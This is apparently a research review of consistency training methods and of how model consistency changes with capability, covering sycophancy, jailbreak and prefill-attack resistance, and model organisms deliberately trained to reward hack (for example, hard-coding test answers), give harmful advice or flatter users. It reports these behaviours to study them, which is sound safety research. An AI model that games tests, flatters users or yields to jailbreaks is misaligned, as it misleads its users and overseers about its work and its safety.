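If framing-invariance training taught models to ignore irrelevant pressure in general, training against one kind of pressure should help with others. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B. BCT against jailbreaks cut the model's biased reasoning rate to 42% of its original level, although the training contained no sycophancy examples. Oddly, the same training did nothing to stop jailbreaks, so the fall in sycophancy can't have come from a general resistance to manipulation that also covered jailbreaks.

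Ordinary fine-tuning may account for some of this transfer. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the same model on 1,868 everyday instructions with no consistency target. Afterward it resisted a user's wrong suggestion on 74% of questions, up from 65%, partly because it had learned to state its answers in a form the test could parse.

Transfer can also do harm. Gemma models begin to produce distressed-sounding replies when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject 20 answers in a row and used another model to score how frustrated each reply sounded. Before training, 62% of the final replies on ordinary chat requests sounded highly frustrated. BCT, with calm replies as its targets, reduced this to zero, while ACT, AttCT and MLPCT raised it to 85–90%.

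The activation-based methods probably failed because they had too little to compare. The clean prompt contained only the original question, whereas the frustration built up over a long conversation that had no clean version. These methods have the same difficulty with prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. A model's activations on the prompt don't depend on text that comes later, so they are identical with and without the attack. ACT gave Llama 3.1 8B almost no protection against these attacks and lowered its MMLU score from 59.4% to 50.6%. BCT stopped the attacks completely and lowered the model's score by less than a point. In a post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend activation-based methods only where the wrapped text has a close clean counterpart, and BCT where the problem develops over a reply or conversation.

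After BCT against frustration, the model was also more likely to adopt the views of a notorious figure, such as Hitler or Genghis Khan, when a prompt ended with background facts about that figure. Its average alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to cooperate with whatever the user seemed to want.

The effect of frustration training on jailbreaks is unclear because two tables in the paper conflict. In one, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 49% before training to 87% after. The other gives the same two figures as the share of harmful requests the model refused. The training either badly weakened the model's refusals or greatly strengthened them.

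The MMLU results from the frustration experiments are also hard to interpret. Models scored 77.5% after BCT and about 74.5% after the three activation-based methods, compared with a baseline of 78.6%. But that baseline is a published figure for Gemma 3 27B, and the researchers measured the untrained model at 73.8% in their own sycophancy experiments. The apparent losses may only reflect a difference between two versions of the test.

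### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. Imran and colleagues designed rate matching consistency training (RMCT) to avoid this. It samples many responses to the clean and wrapped prompts, then checks only how often each set contains a particular behaviour, such as choosing the answer the user suggested. Each response $i$ to the wrapped prompt earns a reward of

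$$r_i=-(p_{\text{wrapped}}-p_{\text{clean}})\,(T_i-p_{\text{wrapped}})$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and the two values of $p$ are the rates at which the behaviour occurs. Suppose the model picks the suggested answer in 40% of its responses to the wrapped prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one. A response that picks it earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. Nothing in the formula penalizes a model for mentioning the user's opinion in its reasoning.

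RMCT can also work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates for several framings towards their average. A developer could use it to make a model behave the same way in different languages, for example.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to resist one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five others. RMCT reduced the influence of the new cues on both models. BCT reduced it about as much on Llama but had no clear effect on average on gpt-oss-20b. Neither model became significantly less likely to mention any of the new cues after RMCT. RMCT needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 16,384 responses to them and used roughly four times as much computing power.

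The only measure of general ability was accuracy on clean questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects. Llama's score went from 13% to 18% with RMCT and to 16% with BCT, while gpt-oss-20b's went from 11% to 10% with RMCT and to 14% with BCT. All these changes are within the margin of error. The test was also so hard for these models that it could easily have failed to detect a change in their ability on more ordinary problems.

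### The size and direction of spillover

The table below shows each study's main safety result and the change in general ability. For studies of several models, the figures are averages unless listed separately. "Biased reasoning" means the biased reasoning rate.

| Study | Training | Change in safety | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | BCT, one model | Biased reasoning on new cues: 43% → 27% | Clean-prompt accuracy: −1.4 points |
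| Irpan and colleagues | ACT against sycophancy, five models | Avoids the user's wrong answer: 67% → 77% | MMLU: −0.3 points |
| Gautam and colleagues | AttCT against sycophancy, five models | Biased reasoning: down to 2% of original level | MMLU: +0.6 points |
| Gautam and colleagues | MLPCT against sycophancy, five models | Biased reasoning: down to 19% of original level | MMLU: −0.3 points |
| Han and colleagues | OPCT against sycophancy, three models | Sycophantic answers: 15.4% → 8.1% | Clean-prompt accuracy: about the same |
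| Han and colleagues | OPCT against jailbreaks, three models | Successful attacks: 96% → 0.4% | GPQA −7, MATH-500 −8, IFEval −12 points |
| Han and colleagues | BCT against jailbreaks, three models | Successful attacks: 96% → 10% | GPQA −34, MATH-500 −36, IFEval −37 points |
| Imran and colleagues | RMCT, two models | Follows new cues less often | Humanity's Last Exam: +5 and −1 points, within error |

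Training against misleading suggestions left accuracy on ordinary questions roughly unchanged, as the theory predicts. The experiments can't rule out a gain of about a point, but they make it unlikely that this training usually produces gains as large as those from majority-vote rewards, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH-500 by 15 points. Training against jailbreaks is more likely to reduce general ability, at least when the training data is mostly refusals.

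Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and fairly small models. Only Han and colleagues offer a dependable test of mathematics, because Gautam and colleagues' GSM8K scores may be faulty. None of the studies measured programming, work with long documents, or long agentic tasks. An agent reads web pages, error messages and other people's comments, and learning to ignore the ones that are wrong or misleading could make it noticeably more capable, even if its MMLU score stayed the same.

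## Tests on models deliberately trained to misbehave

Consistency training can make a misbehaving model worse. In the largest test so far, it reduced cheating and harmful advice more often than not, but it reduced sycophancy in only a quarter of the runs. ACT and BCT had the largest effects, but both also left models scoring close to chance on MMLU. Many of those models had probably stopped working properly, so the changes in their behaviour are weak evidence about safety.

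Africa and Mani ran this test at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They started with model organisms, which are models they had deliberately given a fault, and measured whether consistency training removed the fault or strengthened it. Most earlier experiments started with models that behaved well on plain questions.

### Inducing a fault, then retraining

Each run had three phases:

1. Fine-tune an open model on examples that induce the fault.
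2. Have the faulty model answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to turn its answers into pseudo-labels.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on the pseudo-labels, then measure the fault again.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B first learns to cheat. It then writes three answers to each of 500 new prompts, and the researchers keep the answer it was most confident in for each prompt. The model then trains on those 500 answers, although nobody has checked whether they involve cheating.

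The table shows the four faults and how common each was before retraining.

| Fault | Training that induced it | What the test counts | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Examples of gaming a flawed scoring rule | Cheating, such as hard-coding the answers to test cases | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | Harmful answers to open-ended questions on other subjects | 18.0% |
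| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews where the word "ambiance" goes with a good rating | Ratings that follow the word instead of the review | 40.3% |
| Sycophancy | Divisor problems where the user is right and the model agrees | Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 77.6% |

The sycophancy training used only about 20 examples, all with correct answers. The models learned to agree with users in general from these examples.

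Africa and Mani trained five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters five times each per fault, using different random seeds, and two 70-billion-parameter models once each per fault. That makes 27 model organisms per fault and 108 in all. They left out runs in which the first phase failed to induce the fault.

Besides ACT and BCT, which train on pairs of clean and wrapped prompts, they tested five ways of producing pseudo-labels:

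- **Self-confidence** samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- **Diverse decoding** produces three answers by different decoding procedures and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- **Multi-view consistency** asks for a plain answer, a chain of thought and a structured answer. It keeps the plain answer only if at least one of the others agrees with it.
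- **Self-refinement** has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- **Self-rewarding** has the model grade its answer from 0 to 5, then trains it on the answer with the grade attached.

None of these is a majority vote, so the results bear only indirectly on the majority-vote rewards that raised mathematics scores.

The paper reports 602 runs: 482 with the five pseudo-label methods on the smaller models, 40 with the same methods on the 70B models, and 80 with ACT and BCT combined. Its detailed results list 80 runs for each of ACT and BCT, which would bring the total to 682.

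### Which faults grew and which shrank

The table shows the average change in each fault on the smaller models, in percentage points. A negative number means the model misbehaved less. The last row is a control, greedy self-training, in which the model trains on its own greedy answer to each prompt.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
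| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Greedy self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

ACT and BCT removed most of the reward hacking and nearly all of the emergent misalignment, but they also produced the largest increases in sycophancy. Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on how often each fault decreased. Across all seven methods and model sizes, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%.

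For the last figure, the other 75% of runs include any in which sycophancy stayed the same, as well as any in which it rose. A model that already agreed with every wrong answer could not get any worse. This may be why greedy self-training reduced sycophancy in only 30% of runs even though it lowered sycophancy slightly on average.

### When choosing the best answer backfires

Some of these methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a simple result about when this increases misbehaviour. Let

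$$\eta(s)=P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{score}=s)$$

be the chance that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned, meaning that it shows the fault. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is misaligned at least as often as a random one, and choosing from more candidates can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are misaligned compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is misaligned 40% of the time. With three candidates, at least one scores high in seven cases out of eight, so the chosen answer is misaligned

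$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 60\%+\tfrac{1}{8}\times 20\%=55\%$$

of the time. If the low-scoring answers were the worse ones, the rate would fall to 25%. If both groups were misaligned equally often, choosing by score would make no difference.

The data came closest to the last case. When Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, the share of misaligned answers usually varied by less than 10 percentage points across groups. In a typical example it ranged from 47% to 56%, so always picking the top scorers would change the rate by only a few points. The clearest exception was reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the highest-scoring answers were less misaligned than the lowest-scoring ones. Africa and Mani treat this as a case where selection should increase misbehaviour, but their own proposition implies that selection should reduce it, and reward hacking on that model did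 fall.

### A shift in the training data

If choosing among answers has little effect, the changes must have another cause. Africa and Mani propose that the pseudo-labels as a group differ from what the model would normally write, and that training on them changes the model whichever candidate the method picks.

Their main evidence comes from reward hacking tests on Llama-3.1-8B in which they varied the number of candidates. With a single candidate, so that there is no selection, they report reductions of 17.1% for self-confidence, 14.6% for diverse decoding and 22.0% for self-rewarding. With 16 candidates, the reductions are only 9.8%, 9.8% and 7.3%.

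These effects are probably much smaller than they look, because they are almost certainly relative changes, while the paper elsewhere measures changes in percentage points. The starting rate was 22.78%, which is 41 cases out of 180, and nearly all the reported changes are multiples of 1/41. A 22.0% reduction would then mean 9 fewer cases of cheating, or 5 percentage points. A count of 41 in 180 varies by about 6 through chance, so this experiment can't show whether selection matters.

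In another experiment, Africa and Mani replaced half of the pseudo-labels with answers from a different model. When the answers came from the original Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained to cheat, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. Answers from the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct shrank it from 24.9% to 2.4%. Africa and Mani conclude that the source of the labels matters more than their quality. The two starting figures should have been the same, since neither involved any replacement, so differences of about 5 points are probably noise. The gap between 39.0% and 2.4% is harder to dismiss as noise.

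Greedy self-training is the better test because it uses no scoring, filtering or revision. It reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, more than three of the five pseudo-label methods did, and it reduced emergent misalignment in 80% of runs, though by less than a point on average. Some of the apparent benefit of consistency methods would therefore come from any further training on the model's own answers. Diverse decoding is an exception, since it reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control in matching runs.

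The control barely changed average sycophancy, while four of the five pseudo-label methods raised it. Africa and Mani infer that scoring or selecting answers makes sycophancy worse, but this inference is shaky. Self-refinement and self-rewarding raised sycophancy most, yet neither chooses among several answers in the main experiments. Diverse decoding does, and it slightly reduced sycophancy. Only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the control in matched runs. The control also always used the model's most likely tokens, while most of the other methods sampled at random.

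The researchers got a similar pattern when an outside reward model did the choosing. Reward hacking fell by 6.2 points on average and sycophancy rose by 1.5. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. This small increase in sycophancy doesn't seem to depend on the model judging its own work.

The data-shift explanation remains a hypothesis. Africa and Mani define a way to measure the size of the shift but don't test whether methods with a larger shift cause larger changes in behaviour. They describe a full causal account as an open question.

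### Why sycophancy might be harder to remove

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic replies nearly always followed the same template of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, such as repeating a question to inflate a count or guessing at test cases. When they gave the same prompts to an 8B and a 70B model, the two models' answers differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This comparison doesn't measure how stable either model's own behaviour is.

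Ordinary safety training may offer some protection against rising sycophancy. With the five pseudo-label methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points on the Instruct version, which had already been trained to follow instructions and respond to human preferences. The researchers recommend fixing sycophancy before applying consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

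The comparison covers only one pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version. These methods raised sycophancy by an average of about 4 points across all five smaller models, but nearly all of that increase came from the base Llama-3.1-8B, where sycophancy rose 19.8 points. The Instruct version barely changed, so the other three models must have averaged a rise of less than a point. Two of those three, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, were also base models, so lack of instruction training can't be the whole reason for the rise, and the cause may be peculiar to Llama-3.1-8B.

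### Opposite results on ordinary models

Irpan and colleagues found that ACT and BCT made most ordinary models less sycophantic. In a footnote, Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the models they started with. Their model organisms were already sycophantic, so the clean-prompt answers they were trained to copy were often sycophantic too.

An experiment by Gautam and colleagues shows that BCT can work on models with an induced fault if they answer clean prompts well. The researchers fine-tuned three models on harmful advice, using a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described the bad behaviour. The models learned to misbehave mainly when that prompt was present. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, they gave almost no misaligned answers without the prompt, but 29% to 40% of their answers were misaligned with it.

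The researchers then used BCT to train each model to give its good answers even when the prompt included the instruction. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero after training on fewer than 200 examples per model. Extra training on everyday instructions only partly worked. The improvement from BCT also carried over to paraphrases of the instruction, though the most extreme prompt, which told the model to be malicious and evil, still produced some misaligned answers on two of the three datasets.

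The footnote explains Africa and Mani's own results less well. The clean prompt in their divisor example contains no user opinion, so the model might get the answer wrong, but not by agreeing with the user. Reward hacking is a bigger problem for the explanation. Those model organisms cheated on about three-quarters of the tests, so their answers should have contained plenty of cheating for them to copy, yet ACT and BCT cut the rate by about 50 percentage points. A simpler explanation for both results is that training damaged the models.

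### The 70B models

On the two 70B models, the result for reward hacking reversed. All ten runs with pseudo-label methods made it worse, by 23.0 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, by 22.2 points on average, and spurious correlation fell in nine. Sycophancy rose by 8.2 points on average but fell in four runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that cheating survives retraining in larger models because those models cheat more coherently. If that were generally true, results from small models would be a poor guide to the models that companies deploy. But the ten runs came from only two model organisms, each retrained by five methods, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent tests. They also trained the 70B models at a lower learning rate and with more passes through the data, and either change could have affected how firmly the models learned to cheat. Africa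 and Mani call these results exploratory.

### Did the retrained models still work?

The paper reports scores on general benchmarks after retraining. It also reports scores on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is safer.

| Method | MMLU | GPQA | TruthfulQA | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pseudo-label methods | 52–53% | 21–29% | 35–39% | 0.065–0.141 |
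| ACT | 28.2% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 0.050 |
| BCT | 25.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.015 |

Africa and Mani interpret this as ACT and BCT trading capability for safety. But random guessing would score 25% on both MMLU and GPQA, so a score of 25.7% on MMLU is no evidence that the model can answer the questions. The GPQA scores are far below chance, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of the answers, either because they were in the wrong format or because they were nonsense. The MMLU test may have avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, which always produces a choice.

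A broken model would also produce most of the safety results. It couldn't give useful help with a harmful request, so its StrongREJECT score would be near zero. It couldn't carry out a clever cheat, so reward hacking would fall. The test for emergent misalignment counts only answers that are both coherent and harmful, so incoherent answers wouldn't count as misaligned. For sycophancy, however, the judge had to mark every reply as either agreeing with the user or correcting the mistake. A nonsensical reply doesn't correct the mistake, so the judge may have marked it as agreement. Damage to the model could therefore reduce measured reward hacking while increasing measured sycophancy.

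Some ACT runs may not have broken the model. ACT's MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points, about what we would expect if one run in eight still scored 52% and the rest scored at chance. BCT's standard deviation was only 2 points, so nearly all of its runs must have scored close to chance.

These methods don't always do this much damage. In the sycophancy experiments by Gautam and colleagues, neither lowered the MMLU score of an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The damage may come from how Africa and Mani applied the methods. Their appendix describes comparing the end of the clean prompt with the end of the wrapped one, but the two prompts end in different words in both of the sample pairs they print. If the program lined up the final tokens anyway, it would have trained the model to process unrelated words in the same way. The appendix also describes a form of BCT that matches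 probabilities over these endings, while the main text describes the usual method of training on a saved response.

Some models may also have been damaged before the third phase. The paper gives no MMLU scores from before retraining, and the scores from afterwards are inconsistent. The 482 runs with pseudo-labels average about 52% when grouped by method, but what appear to be the same runs average about 33% when grouped by model, with model averages ranging from 42% for Llama-3.1-8B down to 25% for Mistral-7B. A third average, from the end of training, is 38.5%. The 52% figure may therefore come from only some of the models, in which case comparing it with the scores for ACT and BCT partly compares different models. Mistral-7B scored at chance with every pseudo-label method, which suggests that the first phase had already broken it or that the test didn't work on it.

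These scores can't show whether consistency training made any of the models more capable. The abstract of an earlier version, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, said such methods improve reasoning, but the experiments don't test that claim.

Leaving out the two suspect methods, ACT and BCT, also changes the safety results. Reward hacking then fell in 72 of 135 runs (53%), and most of the average reduction came from diverse decoding. Emergent misalignment fell in 64% of runs, usually by a small amount. Sycophancy still fell in only 25% of runs, so the warning that consistency training doesn't reliably remove it still applies.

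## Comparisons across models: does consistency improve as capability grows?

More capable models are not reliably more consistent. They often cope better with typos and odd formatting, and on one test their stated preferences contradict each other less. But AI agents still get different results when they repeat a task, and in a 2024 comparison, more capable models were more sycophantic. These gaps leave room for safety work on consistency, which would add little if consistency came automatically with capability. Most of this evidence compares existing models, so it can't show what consistency training would do to any one of them.

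### Safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. To find out which safety benchmarks allow this, they compared safety scores with general ability in three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescale every test to have the same average and spread.
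2. Combine the 12 scores into one weighted sum, the *capabilities score*. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, picks the weights that spread the models out most.
3. Compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on a safety benchmark. The result, a Spearman correlation, is 100% if the two orders match and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

For the 26 chat models, the capabilities score captured 70.8% of the variation in the test results. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny model, scored −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85. The table shows some of the correlations for chat models. For the two calibration measures, the comparison is with MMLU accuracy instead of the capabilities score.

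| Benchmark | What a better score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Probabilities are closer to the right answers | 95.5% |
| ANLI | Judges correctly whether one sentence follows from another, on examples chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | 65.5% |
| Calibration error | Confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
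| Human-written jailbreaks | Fewer attacks succeed | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −66.8% |

Pairs of capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly may be measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, their summary of the work, reports that about half the benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability.

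The two calibration measures differ so much because the Brier score, which is the mean squared error, also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model that is right 90% of the time but always states 80% has worse calibration and a lower error of 0.10, made up of 0.01 for the mismatch and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

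AdvGLUE has a similar problem as a measure of invariance to framing. It counts correct answers to altered questions, so a model can do well by being good at the original task. Scores on the original tasks correlated with capability at 61.7%, nearly the same as scores on the altered ones. The higher scores of more capable models therefore don't show that rewording affects them less.

### The negative result for sycophancy

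The more capable models in Ren and colleagues' sample were more sycophantic. The correlation between capability and the sycophancy score is negative because they rescaled every safety benchmark so that a higher number was safer. The 27 base models, which had no chat training, showed nearly the same correlation (−65.6%). In one passage they call the chat models' correlation "low", but its magnitude is about the same as that of a typical correlation between two capability tests.

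Part of the explanation may be that a weak model fails to detect which answer the user prefers, and so seems less sycophantic than a model that detects the preference and gives that answer.

However, before Irpan and colleagues trained their five models, those with higher MMLU scores were usually better at avoiding a wrong answer suggested by the user. These questions had right answers, so a model that knew more had more reason to resist the suggestion. Greater capability may therefore help a model resist false suggestions about facts without making it less inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

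All the models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, before developers began to sell models that reason at length. The result is useful as history but is weak evidence about current models. The paper's safety benchmarks also omit two kinds of consistency, agreement across samples and logical coherence.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It builds on an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue its goals with great coherence. The paper tests that assumption by measuring agreement across samples, meaning whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt.

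It splits a model's average error into *bias*, the error of its average answer, and *variance*, the scatter of individual answers around that average. In the version based on squared error, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2=\|y-\bar f\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ is one sampled answer and $\bar f$ is the average of the samples. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

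Suppose a model has to choose between 7 and 14 as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and picks 7 in six of ten samples. We can write the correct answer, 7, as (1, 0) and 14 as (0, 1). Each wrong sample has a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, so the average squared error over all ten is 0.8. The average answer is (0.6, 0.4), which gives a squared bias of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.48/0.8, or 60%.

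Error-incoherence for a set of questions is total variance divided by total error. Two models could each be right 90% of the time on ten questions. The first might always fail the same question and always answer the other nine correctly, which gives an error-incoherence of zero. The second might fail each question one time in ten, which gives 90%. Voting across many samples would correct nearly all of the second model's errors and none of the first's.

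The measure therefore describes the kind of errors a model makes, not their number. In the two-option example it even equals the model's success rate, so it rises from 0% to 50% when a model goes from never being right to being right half the time.

### Model size and length of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks covered science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a log-probability version of the split, but the squared-error version gave similar patterns.

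Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Some of that trend may come from how consistency is defined, because a larger model that sometimes solves a problem will usually show more variance than a small model that always fails.

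RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the abstract gives too much weight to cases where larger models were less coherent. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the paper measured. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that a single figure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

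The result for reasoning length was more uniform. Errors were less consistent on questions that took longer to reason through. Such questions are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had noticeably higher error-incoherence than shorter attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

This comparison holds the question fixed but doesn't establish the cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a longer one could support more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering.

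### Do preferences become more coherent?

The strongest claim that coherence grows with scale concerns preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then tested whether each model's choices were consistent. A model is inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

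They also fitted a model in which the value of each outcome $x$ varies randomly around an average $m_x$, with variance $v_x$:

$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the two averages, scaled by the random variation, and $\Phi$ converts it into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose $x$ 84% of the time. The formula predicted choices better for larger language models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as standard decision theory requires.

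These results held when the researchers translated the prompts into seven languages or changed the phrasing and option labels, according to a summary in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). But the method can hide inconsistency caused by the order of the options, which should be irrelevant. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent between the two outcomes.

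Forcing a choice may also create preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and these neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that models value lives in some countries above others. A scale with no neutral option produced a similar ranking, but adding a neutral midpoint led to very different results.

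Even stable preferences may have little influence outside the test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reproduced the coherent choices, then offered models their preferred outcomes as a reward for good work. Their work was no better than when they were offered outcomes they disliked or no reward.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave newer models a more demanding test. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. For example, if the original is that a polluted river becomes clean enough for fish, a better version might be that it becomes clean enough to swim in. A model that prefers the original to some unrelated outcome should prefer the better version to that outcome at least as often.

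The researchers compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if its preference for the ladder's outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The table shows how often models passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
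| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.0% | – |

The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini, and the small, much older Llama model beat it even when GPT-5.4 could reason. GPT-5.4 could distinguish the better versions, since it ordered them correctly about 99% of the time when it compared them directly. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score by nearly nine points.

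However, the ranking is hard to trust. A model that always picks the unrelated statement, however good the alternative becomes, also passes because its preference never falls. This may have raised the pass rate of Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which was the highest. Its choices showed a significant trend across the seven versions in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning.

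The two studies may both be right. Many of the questions in *Utility Engineering* paired very different outcomes, which a capable model can rank without contradicting itself. Similar outcomes are harder to rank consistently. Together, the studies suggest that scale removes the most obvious contradictions but not the subtler ones.

### Rewording and repeated runs

Recent tests of rewording also show limited gains in consistency. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning. For each type of change, the table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost under the worst alteration, averaged over the benchmarks. The last column averages these losses over four types of change, including added punctuation and irrelevant context.

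| Model | Typos and spacing | Paraphrases | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't solve the problem. Their figures support a milder conclusion. The largest model in each open family lost the least overall, but even Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to typos and spacing. Chain-of-thought reasoning cut Opus's average loss under three of the most damaging alterations only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

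The small losses from paraphrasing don't prove that the models' answers stayed the same. Gains and losses may have nearly cancelled out, as in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write the paraphrases, which may have made some questions clearer.

The most recent evidence on agents comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on all five attempts, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The latest models handled reworded instructions modestly better, and their confidence matched their accuracy noticeably better.

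Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. The scoring could also contribute, because a weak agent that always fails counts as more consistent than a better one that sometimes succeeds. As models approach perfect accuracy on a given test, this effect should reverse and consistency should rise.

### Why correlations can't predict the effect of training

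In *The Hot Mess of AI*, attempts with longer reasoning had less consistent errors. But when Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. The correlation may arise because something that lengthens an attempt, such as an early wrong turn, also makes its answer less predictable. Raising the budget doesn't add wrong turns and may help the model recover from them.

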